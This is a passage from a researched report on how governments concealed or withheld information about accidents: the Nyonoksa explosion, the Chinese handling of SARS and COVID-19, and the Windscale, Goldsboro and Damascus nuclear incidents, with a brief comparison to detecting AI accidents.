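The official account of what had exploded also changed. Officials first denied that radioactive material was involved, then said the test had used an "isotope power source" for a rocket engine. On 26 August a Russian diplomat linked the accident to weapons development. That November President Putin told the families of the dead that their relatives had been working on an "unparalleled" weapon, and his spokesman said the investigation's findings would stay secret.

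Roshydromet's measurements again undermined the official version. The agency published a list of isotopes found in Severodvinsk, including strontium-91 and barium-139. These form when atoms split, and they disappear within hours or days. An isotope power source, which runs on the decay of material made long before, would not contain them. The Norwegian nuclear expert Nils Bøhmer concluded that a reactor had been involved.

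This time a rival government quickly publicized the accident. Four days after the explosion, President Trump suggested on Twitter that a nuclear-powered cruise missile had failed. In October an American diplomat told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while the Russians were recovering such a missile from the seabed. Some Western arms experts doubted that the missile was involved. Publicizing the accident raised no awkward questions at home because the United States, unlike at the time of Kyshtym, had no similar technology of its own.

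### The stations that went silent

The CTBTO announced on 10 August that four of its stations had registered an event matching the explosion. The same day, its two Russian air-sampling stations nearest the site, Dubna and Kirov, stopped transmitting. Two more, Bilibino and Zalesovo, stopped later. In a simulation posted by the CTBTO's head, the plume reached Dubna on 10 August and Kirov on 11 August, according to Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019).

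Russian officials told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues." Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov later said that sharing the data was "entirely voluntary" and that the accident was none of the organization's business. A CTBTO spokesperson confirmed to ABC News that sharing was voluntary, because the treaty was not yet in force. At least one station was transmitting again by 20 August.

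Russia probably switched the stations off, though nobody has proved it. It had seven air-sampling stations in the network. *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?* (Bushuev and Lasica, 2019) reported that five went offline, one more than most accounts give. The two that kept working, in Ussuriysk and Kamchatka, were away from the cloud's path, as Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) noted. If five stations had failed at random, the chance that these two would be the ones left working was 1 in 21. Both are on Russia's Pacific side, so a regional network fault could also explain the pattern, but the station at Bilibino, in the far northeast, went silent too.

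Stations abroad had already registered the explosion by the time of the shutdown, but the shutdown may have concealed the details. Foreign specialists could have used filters near the plume to identify the kind of reactor that had failed. The best-placed stations outside Russia were in Mongolia and northern China, and the CTBTO did not publish their measurements.

### The limits of foreign detection

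In 2017 outsiders knew of the ruthenium release about six days afterward and had identified a probable source region within six weeks, but this did not force an admission. Chernobyl's fallout had been dangerous enough that neighboring governments needed answers, as Sweden did after the alarm at Forsmark. The ruthenium cloud was harmless, so governments had less reason to press Russia. The 1986 convention on early notification was little help, since Russia could argue that the ruthenium endangered nobody abroad and that Nyonoksa was a weapons accident.

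Instruments also reveal little about an accident's cause. The filters showed that somebody had mishandled recently spent reactor fuel, and roughly where, but not whether managers had overruled an engineer or a valve had failed. Operators of similar plants would need to know the cause to avoid the same accident.

Other countries can detect an accident only if something measurable crosses the border. Hardly anything did even after the Nyonoksa explosion. A Norwegian station over 800 kilometers away found traces of radioactive iodine, but Norway finds such traces six to eight times a year and could not tie these to the explosion. A near miss usually emits nothing, and many AI accidents may not either. In September 1957, no foreign air filter could have revealed that the cooling had failed in a tank at Mayak while there was still time to prevent the explosion.

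## China from SARS to Wuhan, 2002–2020

Foreign instruments cannot detect a new disease until an infected person crosses a border, so at first the rest of the world depends on what doctors and officials choose to report. Chinese officials hid much of the SARS epidemic of 2002–2003. The government then built a reporting system designed to prevent local officials from blocking reports. In December 2019 officials in Wuhan got around it, and the first warnings of COVID-19 reached Beijing and the World Health Organization (WHO) through leaks.

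### SARS in Guangdong and Beijing

SARS, or severe acute respiratory syndrome, is a pneumonia that killed 774 people worldwide. The first known patient fell ill in Foshan, in the southern province of Guangdong, in mid-November 2002. According to a chapter by the political scientist Yanzhong Huang in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), health workers noticed the disease by mid-December, and experts from the province and the health ministry finished a report on 27 January. The report was marked "top secret," and for three days nobody authorized to open it was available. The province then sent hospitals a bulletin, but most health workers were away for the New Year holiday.

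The secrecy followed from regulations that the health ministry and the state secrecy bureau issued in January 1996. According to ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS*, these made any outbreak a state secret until the ministry announced it, so a doctor who told a journalist risked prosecution. As with American classification, an outbreak could become secret without anyone deciding to hide it. Guangdong's health officials could not discuss the report with other provinces or with Hong Kong. When northern China's first SARS patient reached a military hospital in Beijing on 2 March, the doctors there knew little about the disease.

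Opening the report sooner might not have helped much, because it did not mention that the disease seemed especially contagious. By the end of February nearly half of the 900 patients in Guangzhou, the provincial capital, were health workers.

Rumors of a "deadly flu" spread by text message in early February, and people bought up antibiotics, as well as vinegar to boil as a disinfectant. On 11 February provincial officials admitted to 305 cases. Twelve days later the province's propaganda bureau stopped press coverage again, shortly before the national legislature's annual meeting in March.

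City officials in Beijing hid the scale of the epidemic from Communist Party leaders as well as the public, and military hospitals kept their figures from the health ministry. In early April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, announced that SARS was under control and that Beijing had only 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at a military hospital, knew of 50 cases in his hospital alone, according to The Japan Times' *The man who tore down the cloak of silence* (2003). Jiang emailed two television stations, which did nothing with the story. *Time* magazine published it on 9 April.

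The leadership took another week to change course. On 13 April Premier Wen Jiabao still said the epidemic was "under effective control," though he also called the situation extremely grave, as Fewsmith recorded in the *China Leadership Monitor*. On 17 April the party's top committee warned officials against hiding cases, and three days later the health minister and Beijing's mayor lost their posts. Beijing's official count rose tenfold within two weeks of the letter and then doubled in three days. The government also announced that a submarine accident had killed 70 people that spring, an unusual disclosure for a military disaster.

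Jiang's letter worked partly because it contained a number that others could check. WHO, which had accepted the government's account until then, demanded access to Beijing's military hospitals. It also helped that Jiang was a senior doctor who signed his name, and that foreign editors did not answer to the propaganda bureau. But the letter came almost five months after the first case.

### A reporting system meant to bypass local officials

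Before SARS, reports of infectious disease went up monthly, one level of government at a time. On 1 January 2004 the government replaced this long chain, of the kind that had failed at Chernobyl, with an online system in which a hospital could enter a case that national officials would see at once. Each entry went into a central database open to the health ministry and the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC), the national public health agency, according to *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses* (Lv, Luo and Duckett, 2021). Echowall, a website about China, reports that the network extended to township hospitals.

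Hospitals could also report "pneumonia of unknown cause," a category meant to catch a new disease before anyone had identified it. The system had successes. A *New York Times* investigation reprinted in The New Zealand Herald noted that in November 2019 China CDC alerted the public to pneumonic plague in Inner Mongolia after only two cases. In July 2019 more than 8,200 officials took part in an online outbreak drill. Gao Fu, China CDC's director, said that year that there would never be another SARS incident.

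But the first step was still under local control. Doctors had no access to the system. An office in each hospital entered the cases, and the hospital answered to the city's health commission. China CDC ran the database but could not order anyone to use it. The law punished officials who concealed an outbreak, but it set no penalty for leaving a case out of the system, and the two-hour deadline for hospitals to report unknown infections was only a technical standard.

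A 2007 emergency law made matters worse by putting local governments in charge of handling all but the most serious health emergencies, including deciding whether to warn the public. Lv and colleagues point out that local leaders' promotions depended mainly on economic growth and social stability, so they had a strong reason to delay warnings.

### How the news left Wuhan

On 27 December 2019 Zhang Jixian, a lung specialist in Wuhan, told her supervisors about a family of three with an unexplained pneumonia that she had concluded must be infectious. The same day a commercial laboratory telephoned another hospital, Wuhan Central, to say that a patient had a new coronavirus. The Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, a chronology prepared for Congress, records both events.

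Hospitals phoned local disease-control offices about such patients instead of entering them in the national system. By 30 December those offices had counted 25 cases. That afternoon the Wuhan health commission sent hospitals an "urgent notice" asking them to report their cases by email, and sent another that evening. Each notice leaked online within 12 minutes.

Ai Fen, head of the emergency department at Wuhan Central, had meanwhile read a laboratory report that a patient had SARS. She circled the word in red and sent a picture to colleagues and a former classmate. Within two hours the picture reached Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the same hospital, who warned his own classmates in a private chat of seven confirmed SARS cases. "So frightening," one of them replied, according to Buckley and Myers (2020). The laboratory had mistaken a new, related virus for the one that causes SARS, but the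 advice to take precautions was sound.

China CDC's director learned of the outbreak that day from social media, according to Yang's *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (2026). One of his deputies later said the direct-reporting system was "not activated that expeditiously" (The China Project, *Cover-ups and mess-ups in Wuhan*, 2020).

The next morning a Chinese financial news outlet, Yicai, confirmed the notices by calling the health commission's public hotline. A machine translation of its story appeared on ProMED, an American mailing list about disease outbreaks, 39 minutes before the commission published its first statement. WHO's headquarters saw the post within a day of the leak and asked its China office to follow up. The Chinese government had not told WHO about the outbreak. WHO made a formal request on 1 January, and China replied on 3 January, although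 international rules allow only 24 hours.

The authorities then acted against the people who had talked. On 1 January Wuhan's police announced that they had dealt with eight people for "spreading rumors," and national television reported it. A hospital official told Ai not to discuss the disease even with her husband. On 3 January police made Li sign a reprimand for a "false statement" that had "severely disturbed social order." Li entered the hospital with the virus nine days later and died on 7 February, aged 33. The reprimands came too late to stop the first warning, but they probably discouraged later ones when doctors and nurses were starting to fall ill.

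### What officials knew and what they announced

For the next three weeks, the government privately judged the outbreak to be much more serious than it said publicly. Much of the evidence comes from internal documents and recordings that the Associated Press obtained and Kang (2021) brought together in *China Confronts COVID-19*.

| Date | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December | Beijing sends its first experts to Wuhan | 27 cases, with links to a seafood market |
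| 5 January | Three state laboratories and a Shanghai group have the virus's full genome; the Shanghai group warns that it probably spreads through breathing | 59 cases; no "clear evidence" of spread between people |
| 11 January | Hospital staff in Wuhan are falling ill | 41 cases, none of them new since 3 January; the first death |
| 14–15 January | The national health chief tells provinces to prepare for a pandemic; China CDC goes to its highest emergency level | Still 41 cases; the risk of sustained spread between people is "low" |
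| 20 January | Experts back from Wuhan brief the cabinet | 198 cases; the virus spreads between people and has infected medical staff |
| 23 January | Officials prepare to close other cities in the province | Wuhan shuts down its public transport and bars residents from leaving |

On 3 January the National Health Commission, the health ministry's successor, secretly ordered laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them to designated institutes, and forbade them to publish anything about the virus without permission. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020), the commission later said it wanted to prevent an accidental release and get consistent results from four state laboratories. This is a reasonable defense of the rule on samples, but publishing a genome sequence can't infect anyone. Some insiders told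 the Associated Press that China CDC's researchers wanted to publish first.

The Wuhan Institute of Virology had the virus's whole genome by 2 January, and the other two state laboratories had it by 5 January. All three published it only after Zhang Yongzhen's group in Shanghai released the genome on 11 January, through an Australian colleague who posted it on an open website. The state laboratories followed within about a day. Because of the delay, a scientist in Bangkok who had worked out part of the sequence of a virus from a sick traveler by 9 January could not show that it was the Wuhan virus until there was a published genome to compare it with.

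Most accounts say health authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification" on 12 January, which looks like punishment for publishing. A later Associated Press investigation, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), dates the closure to 6 January. If that is right and there was only one closure, it came before publication and must have had another reason.

Zhang's group had also sent the sequence on 5 January to GenBank, a database run by the US National Institutes of Health, where it awaited review. Another Chinese researcher had submitted a sequence there on 28 December, according to the South China Morning Post's *China delayed publication of Covid-19 gene sequence in early days of pandemic*. The US government therefore held evidence of the new virus before WHO had heard of the outbreak, but the submission did not alert anyone.

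Case counts were low mostly because of the rules for counting. From 3 January, Wuhan's health commission counted only patients who had been to the seafood market or had close contact with someone who had. This left out anyone infected by a stranger elsewhere in the city, so the official figures could not show that the virus was spreading widely. Cases also needed approval from city and provincial officials. China CDC's internal bulletins registered no new cases from 5 to 17 January, a period that covered the annual political meetings of both the city and the province. The national figures did not change even after a team in Shenzhen, outside Wuhan's province, confirmed the virus in six members of one family on 12 January and told disease-control offices at every level.

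A confirmed case in Thailand, announced on 13 January, finally prompted Beijing to act. The next day Ma Xiaowei, head of the National Health Commission, told provincial officials in a confidential teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS. The commission sent them 63 pages of instructions marked "not to be publicly disclosed." On 15 January China CDC put Li Qun in charge of a group planning its emergency response. The same day, Li told state television that the risk of sustained spread between people was low. The public heard otherwise on 20 January, when Zhong Nanshan, a doctor famous for his work on SARS, confirmed on television that the virus was passing from person to person.

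### Were local or central officials to blame?

Beijing blamed local officials, with some justification, and in February the party removed the top leaders of Wuhan and its province, Hubei. Wuhan's mayor also had a point when he said that the law let him disclose information only with permission from above.

Lv and colleagues put most of the responsibility on local governments. Wuhan's officials kept cases out of the reporting system and narrowed the national experts' criteria. They also ignored Ma's advice of 15 January to restrict large gatherings. Three days later more than 40,000 households held a New Year banquet in a Wuhan neighborhood.

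That case is strong for December and for the undercount in January. But local concealment cannot explain the rest of the delay, since Beijing knew of the outbreak by 31 December. Central officials restricted publication, held back the genome, and did not warn the public for six days after telling the provinces to prepare for a pandemic. Wuhan could also ignore Ma's advice more easily because the public did not know how worried he was. The central party had also set the promotion rules that rewarded local leaders for a calm January.

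Some of the delay came from honest error. A China CDC virologist said that Wuhan's leaders seemed to expect the outbreak to fade, as small outbreaks of bird flu had. Two teams of national experts looked for severe cases with ties to the market and found no clear sign of spread between people. The missing cases also misled some China CDC researchers, who took the apparent lack of new infections as evidence that the virus did not spread easily, much as Moscow had relied on the first radiation readings from Chernobyl.

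Some public health experts defend the timing. Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist in Hong Kong, noted that officials who raise a false alarm lose credibility. Ray Yip, who once headed the American CDC's office in China, said that even if Chinese officials had not said the right thing, "they were doing the right thing." This is a fair defense of waiting a few days to be sure, but it does not justify telling the public that the risk was low while preparing for a pandemic.

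### China's own account, and the comparison with 2003

China gave its official account in a white paper of June 2020, which *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength* summarizes. The account starts with the hospital report of 27 December 2019, followed by Wuhan's public statement of 31 December, and says China had shared the virus's genome with the world by 12 January. The government also says it regularly informed WHO from 3 January and was open and timely throughout.

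These dates are broadly right, but China's official timelines leave out Zhang's group, which was the first to publish the genome. They also date China CDC's own sequencing to 7 January, although a paper by its scientists indicates 3 January, so the delay looks shorter than it was.

Disclosure was still much faster than in 2003. With SARS, the first official press conference came about 12 weeks after the first known illness, and the leadership demanded honest reporting after five months. With COVID-19, the first step took three to four weeks and the second about seven, counting from the first days of December, when the earliest patients described by Chinese doctors and authorities fell ill. Scientists took months to identify the SARS virus but only days to identify the virus that causes COVID-19. The Congressional Research Service agrees that China shared information more quickly and comprehensively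 than in 2003, but doubts that it met its legal duty to give WHO timely and accurate details.

The comparison makes the later response look better than it was, though, because the important measure is how far a disease spreads before people hear of it. By the time Zhong spoke on 20 January, travelers had already carried the virus abroad.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO convened to review the world's handling of the pandemic, faulted authorities in China and elsewhere. In its interim report of January 2021, the panel found that local and national authorities in China could have applied health measures "more forcefully" in January 2020, according to ABC 17 News' *China and WHO acted too slowly to contain Covid-19, says independent panel*. It also found that a "largely hidden epidemic" had contributed to the global spread, as The Journal (2021) reported,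 and that every country where the virus was likely to be spreading should have acted at once. In its main report that May, *COVID-19* (2021), the panel concluded that public and private institutions worldwide had failed to protect people.

### What earlier action might have changed

According to the *New York Times* investigation, one study found that aggressive action a week earlier in January could have cut infections by two-thirds, and another found that acting three weeks earlier might have prevented 95 percent of China's cases.

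A rough calculation shows where such numbers come from. China CDC's retrospective data suggest that the outbreak grew 100- to 200-fold between 2 and 30 January, which means that infections doubled about every four days. A week's delay then multiplies them by

2^(7/4) ≈ 3.4,

so starting a week earlier would avoid about 70 percent of them. Three weeks multiplies them by about 38, and an earlier start would avoid 97 percent.

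The results therefore depend heavily on the growth rate, and on the assumption that the same measures would have worked as well if started sooner. That assumption is hard to believe for the three-week figure. Wuhan's lockdown began on 23 January, and three weeks earlier the city had announced 27 cases and no deaths. Few governments would have confined 11 million people on that evidence, or found them willing to comply. The one-week figure is more useful, because by 16 January the leadership had told its own officials to prepare for a pandemic.

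Both estimates are about earlier action rather than earlier warning. The United States had nearly two months after 20 January to prepare for its own epidemic and used much of that time badly. Earlier disclosure would have given other governments more time, but they might not have used it.

### Where the virus came from is a separate question

The cover-up of the outbreak is poor evidence that the virus escaped from a laboratory. Officials hid SARS in much the same way, and that cover-up can be explained without a laboratory accident. Pathogens did escape from Chinese laboratories in Beijing in 2004 and Lanzhou in 2019, so the possibility is reasonable to investigate. Lv and colleagues argue that Wuhan's officials behaved as if they believed the market was the source, since they closed it and built their case definition around it. This behavior is good evidence of what city officials thought,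 but it reveals little about what scientists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology knew, because the institute answers to the central government.

SAGO, WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens, concluded in its *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) that the available evidence favored spread from animals, but it could not rule out a laboratory accident. China had not shared hundreds of virus sequences from early patients, detailed information about animals sold in Wuhan's markets, or records of the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories.

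### Repairs since 2020

China has since rewritten the rules that failed in Wuhan. According to Yang, two laws that took effect in late 2025 protect people who report disease and forbid officials to interfere with their reports. They also let officials impose the strictest controls before the cause of an outbreak is known. In February 2026 the government announced rewards for the first people to report a major outbreak. Hospitals must also track visits to fever clinics, and health officials monitor online drug sales. These figures could reveal an outbreak even if a hospital never filed a report.

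Yang expects China to handle the next outbreak better, but thinks the first uncertain days will still be the hardest, because local officials may still be punished for reporting bad news to their superiors. The law protects people who make lawful reports, and the government has set up hotlines and official platforms to receive them. But Li Wenliang warned his classmates in a private chat, and it is unclear whether the law would protect a doctor who did the same today.

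## Windscale, Goldsboro and Damascus: what democracies withheld

In the cases so far, authoritarian governments in the Soviet Union, Russia and China hid their accidents, but democracies have withheld information about accidents too. After three accidents in Britain and the United States, officials withheld much of what specialists learned, in one case for 52 years. The public did hear of each accident within days, which partly supports the idea that accidents should be harder to hide in a democracy, because it has an opposition, courts and newspapers that officials don't control.

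### The Windscale fire and the Penney report

On 10 October 1957, eleven days after the waste tank exploded near Kyshtym, workers at Windscale in northwest England found one of the site's two reactors on fire. The reactors made plutonium for British bombs, and fans cooled them by blowing air through their cores. *Windscale nuclear disaster at Sellafield 69 years ago today* (Wishart, 2026) describes how operators increased the airflow to cool the reactor, which fanned the flames. Workers could see fuel channels glowing red, and radioactive material escaped through the chimney.

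The government could hardly have kept the fire secret, because cows ate grass that it had contaminated with radioactive iodine and passed the iodine into their milk. The authorities confiscated the milk from 200 square miles of countryside, according to EBSCO's *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation*. On 15 October the chairman of the Atomic Energy Authority, which ran the site, announced an inquiry under William Penney, the head of Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory.

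Penney's committee began work on 17 October, interviewed 37 people, examined 73 technical exhibits and reported on 26 October. On 8 November, four weeks after the fire, the government published a White Paper, an official statement of its position, based on the committee's findings. The committee's own text, *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*, stayed secret until January 1988.

Prime Minister Harold Macmillan was negotiating with the United States to restart nuclear cooperation, which resumed the following year. According to Richard Wakeford, a radiation scientist quoted in IOP Publishing's *Journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents*, Macmillan thought the report could jeopardize those talks because it clearly identified the failings behind the fire. Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988), a summary of a radio news item, says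 Macmillan ordered a rewrite after warnings that the report would damage public confidence in the nuclear industry. He may have had both motives, neither of which was to keep bomb designs from the Soviet Union.

How much the public missed is less clear. In January 1988 an MP asked what the newly released records meant for nuclear policy. According to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament, the minister Michael Spicer replied that they held nothing about the fire's causes or effects that wasn't already public. Spicer's government supported nuclear power and had a reason to play the papers down. But if he was right, the main technical lesson was already in the White Paper, and Macmillan had mainly withheld details of how badly the organization had performed. The Americans might have found those details useful when deciding whether to share nuclear secrets with that organization.

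### Two hydrogen bombs over North Carolina

In 1961 the US Air Force kept B-52 bombers in the air around the clock with hydrogen bombs aboard, so that a surprise attack could not catch them all on the ground. On the night of 23–24 January one of these planes developed a fuel leak in its right wing, went out of control as it returned to its base at Goldsboro, North Carolina, and broke up. Three of the eight crew died. Two Mark 39 bombs fell out, each with a yield of nearly four megatons, about 250 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

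In a deliberate attack, a Mark 39 would have gone through roughly these steps:

1. The crew pulled safing pins out of the bomb with a cord that ran to the cockpit.
2. The crew used cockpit controls to turn a switch inside the bomb from "safe" to "arm."
3. As the bomb left the plane, rods slid out of it and set off a small generator, which started a low-voltage battery and a timer.
4. Once the bomb had fallen far enough, a pressure switch closed. Current could then flow through the arm/safe switch and connect the firing circuit.
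5. After 42 seconds the timer started a high-voltage battery to charge that circuit.
6. On impact, a crush switch in the nose fired the bomb.

Only the first two steps required a human decision. The other devices responded to the bomb's release, fall and impact, and would do so the same way in an accident as in an attack.

As the plane twisted apart, it pulled out the safing pins. The first bomb then went through the same steps as if the crew had dropped it on purpose. Its parachute opened, its timer ran the full 42 seconds and its crush switch closed when it landed. A February 1961 analysis by Sandia, the weapons laboratory responsible for the bomb's safety engineering, concluded that it did not explode because the arm/safe switch was still at "safe" (National Security Archive, *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident*, 2014).

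The second bomb's parachute failed, so it hit the ground before its timer ran down. Bomb-disposal officers were horrified to find its switch pointing to "arm." Sandia concluded that the impact had turned the indicator and broken the electrical contacts, so the switch had never armed the bomb.

The *Greensboro Record* reported the crash at once under the banner headline "Jet Carrying A-Weapons Crashes," as *Document reveals 1961 nuclear close call over North Carolina* recounts, and the Air Force said there was no danger of a nuclear explosion. That statement was defensible at the time, since the bombs were already lying in a field and nobody had examined them closely. Sandia's analysis a few weeks later made it much harder to defend, but the military insisted for years that the bombs had never been in danger of detonating, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The US Nearly Nuked North Carolina*.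 By then the accident was concealed, because officials who knew how close the bombs had come to detonating were misdescribing it.

Word of the danger reached senior officials. In January 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told a private meeting of officials that "the slightest margin of chance" had averted a nuclear explosion in North Carolina. The physicist Ralph Lapp had already published a similar account in a 1962 book, but he described only one bomb and gave its yield as 24 megatons, six times too high. Like the exaggerated death toll in the first reports from Sverdlovsk, such mistakes made a largely true story easier to dismiss.

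### How close did the bomb come?

In October 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, wrote "Goldsboro Revisited or: How I learned to Mistrust the H-Bomb," a two-page commentary on Lapp's account. Jones corrected Lapp's errors but agreed that the escape had been narrow. By his count, three of the first bomb's four safety devices had failed, leaving "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" to prevent a catastrophe. He thought a short circuit during the breakup could credibly have armed the bomb. He added that a disintegrating B-52 was likely to release its bombs in "a near normal fashion," as The Commercial Dispatch's *U.S. came close to nuclear disaster in 1961* (2013) reported.

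The memo stayed secret until Eric Schlosser, a journalist writing a book on nuclear accidents, obtained it under FOIA. The *Guardian* published it in September 2013 in a report that *Maybe there is a God after all* (Simeon, 2013) reposted.

Some readers thought the alarm was overdone. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, answered them in *The final switch* (2013) by citing a film that Sandia had made for its own staff. In it, one engineer says that some people could say the bomb "worked exactly like designed," while others could say that a single switch had prevented a nuclear explosion. Another adds that this kind of switch had operated by accident in about 30 other incidents. Wellerstein argues that anyone who calls the worry hysterical must explain why the weapon's designers share it.

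"One switch away" describes how many safeguards were left, not the odds of an explosion. Estimating those odds would require knowing how likely a stray current was to reach the switch as the plane broke apart. The 30 accidental operations show that the switch could fail, but calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many switches were in service and for how long.

Another B-52 crash a few weeks later, near Yuba City, California, is better evidence for Jones's view. The bombs on that plane had a newer switch meant to keep even the low-voltage battery from starting. Investigators concluded that a short circuit had probably bypassed the switch and started the batteries in one bomb. That bomb was still several steps from exploding, but it had probably suffered the kind of fault Jones worried about. Jones had good grounds for judging the Mark 39 inadequate for flights like these,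 whatever the odds were at Goldsboro.

Much of the story was public before 2013. McNamara had said in 1983 that the bomb went through six of the seven steps needed to detonate, according to Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013). A UNC Libraries blogger was surprised by the attention the memo received, since a historical article had covered most of it five years earlier. But that article seems to have named the wrong bomb as the one that nearly exploded. The National Security Archive made the same mistake when it published Sandia's analysis in June 2014, and corrected it two days later after hearing from Schlosser. The memo mainly added the judgment of a named expert with access to the classified evidence.

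### Damascus and the warhead nobody would confirm

On the evening of 18 September 1980, an Air Force crew was servicing a Titan II nuclear missile in an underground silo near Damascus, Arkansas. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Titan II Missile Silo Explosion 09.19.1980* (2015) reports that they had forgotten the right wrench and picked up an unauthorized one that was being used as a doorstop. Its heavy socket came off, fell down the silo, bounced and punctured a fuel tank. The crew left the complex, and about 1,400 people evacuated the surrounding area.

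The fuel vapor exploded at about 3 a.m., eight and a half hours after the puncture, fatally injuring one airman and hurting 21 others. The blast blew off the silo's 740-ton door and threw the warhead 600 feet, according to *The Broken Arrow Project*, which combines the Pentagon's accident summaries with notes from an independent research group. The Air Force recovered the warhead intact and found no radioactive contamination.

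Meanwhile, neither the Pentagon nor the Strategic Air Command, which operated the missiles, would say where the warhead was, or even that the missile had carried one. *N-warhead blown clear*, a newspaper report from that week, quotes Air Force officials as saying it was standing policy neither to confirm nor deny the existence of warheads. Staff at the local radio station asked whether the material thrown into the air was radioactive and got no answer. They learned from police radio traffic that officials were searching for the warhead, as one staff member recalled in 501 Life's *Titan II anniversary*.

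The policy makes some sense. If officials denied having nuclear weapons wherever there were none, a refusal to answer would reveal where the weapons were, so they have to refuse every time. It also spares allied governments some embarrassment. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker plane over Palomares, Spain, and one of its hydrogen bombs was lost in the sea for months. Spain had asked the Americans to avoid the nuclear aspect, so Air Force press officers would say only that they had not found "the thing that is not a bomb," the National Security Archive reports.

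The policy of silence protected very little at Damascus. Titan II missiles were built to carry nuclear warheads, and Soviet planners surely assumed that this one had a warhead too. Residents were the ones who needed an answer, because they had to decide how far to drive. Officials had also discussed the bombs at Goldsboro within a day of that accident, so the policy was less firm than the Air Force implied.

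Even an accident this visible could still be partly hidden. Outsiders could see the damage, but they had to rely on officials to tell them how close the warhead had come to detonating. Air Force Secretary Hans Mark said there was no danger, because only a carefully orchestrated series of events could make a warhead explode.

Government specialists at Sandia had been less confident. In classified studies in the mid-1970s, they concluded that nobody could predict the point at which a weapon might detonate in certain accidents. They listed four types of weapon that needed urgent attention, including the B53 bomb, which had essentially the same nuclear design as the Titan II's warhead. Mark may well have been right that the danger was small, but reporters could not have known that these specialists did not share his certainty.

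### How the records came out

The public learned of the Damascus accident within hours, Goldsboro within a day and Windscale within a few days. The safety lessons took decades to come out. The full Windscale report was released after 30 years and Jones's assessment of Goldsboro after 52. A Sandia review describing the doubts about the B53 came out about 33 years after Damascus.

The Windscale papers became public under Britain's thirty-year rule at the start of 1988, without anyone having to request them. The American 25-year schedule did not release Jones's memo, which was nearly 44 years old when it was published.

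FOIA requests can obtain such records, but someone has to know or guess that a document exists, and the process can be slow. In March 2014 the National Security Archive requested an internal history of Sandia's safety work. When it published the history in November 2022, it was still appealing the deletions. Another group, Government Attic, obtained fuller versions of the 1961 Goldsboro reports in 2021, 60 years after the crash. The Archive also spent 12 years on a request and an appeal before a secret report by the president's intelligence advisers was declassified in 2015. It then sued the Defense Intelligence Agency for the memo that had prompted the report.

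Reviewers also disagree about what is still sensitive. Unredacted's *Declassification at the Pentagon II* (2020) reports that the Pentagon withheld nearly all of a 1969 memorandum about a nuclear alert program, even though a government appeals panel had released the same document in full in 2009.

None of these routes works if a ministry can't or won't find the record. Around 22,000 British personnel took part in nuclear tests and radiation experiments between 1952 and 1967, and some later sought compensation for serious illnesses. In December 2018 the defense minister Tobias Ellwood told Parliament that his ministry could find no information suggesting that blood samples had been taken from them to monitor radiation. Ellwood has since said, in *I inadvertently misled parliament over a British nuclear scandal* (2026), that samples were taken across the armed services. If his account is right,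 he passed on a false denial that he believed, as some of the Soviet officials who denied Kyshtym may have done. Nobody has proved that the records were deliberately hidden. In November, King reported in *They knew the harm back then* (2026) that Prime Minister Andy Burnham was expected to set up an independent panel to investigate.

Official accident lists help, but the officials who compile them decide what counts as an accident. The Pentagon's list has 32 serious nuclear weapons accidents from 1950 to 1980. Using the Freedom of Information Act, Schlosser found records of at least 700 "significant" accidents and incidents between 1950 and 1968, involving 1,250 weapons. Many were probably minor, so the gap does not mean that the Pentagon hid hundreds of events like Goldsboro. But the shorter list does not show how often smaller failures happened, and safety engineers look for early signs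 of a big failure in smaller ones.

### Did secrecy delay safer weapons?

At first the secret system responded well to Goldsboro, and specialists knew what to fix without press reports. Engineers had approved the newer switch for the Mark 39 a year before the crash, but neither bomb had it yet. Afterward the military took the remaining bombs that lacked it out of service until they could be modified.

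Safety officials inside government also won some arguments. A review of the Polaris submarine missile found that a knowledgeable crew member could launch one by tampering with its circuits. The Navy proposed a remedy, but Richard Shay of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons development, thought it insufficient. The Navy had to make changes costing millions of dollars, and Shay got a raise.

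Changes that threatened military readiness took much longer. Bombers kept flying with nuclear weapons aboard for seven years after Goldsboro. The Pentagon stopped the flights only after another B-52 crashed in Greenland in January 1968 (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). The accidents in Spain and Greenland had scattered radioactive material on allied territory and caused diplomatic crises, while few people knew how close Goldsboro had come to disaster. This suggests that publicity mattered, though missiles had also made the flights less necessary by 1968, and a third major accident would have been a stronger reason to stop them than the first, even without publicity.

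The dispute over older bombs is stronger evidence. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote that seven weapons carried by aircraft had safety problems and should be retired or modified. The Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission responded with "mostly delaying actions," according to the history that the National Security Archive published. Sandia's staff took a board of burned and crushed weapon parts around to show what accidents could do, and some defense officials were furious because they saw it as an attack on their management. The Defense Department accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979.

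In the 1980s senior officials sidestepped questions about another weapon, a short-range missile that B-52s carried on alert. That changed when Senator John Glenn took an interest, laboratory directors testified to Congress and the *Washington Post* exposed the problem. By the end of 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had permanently banned loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime.

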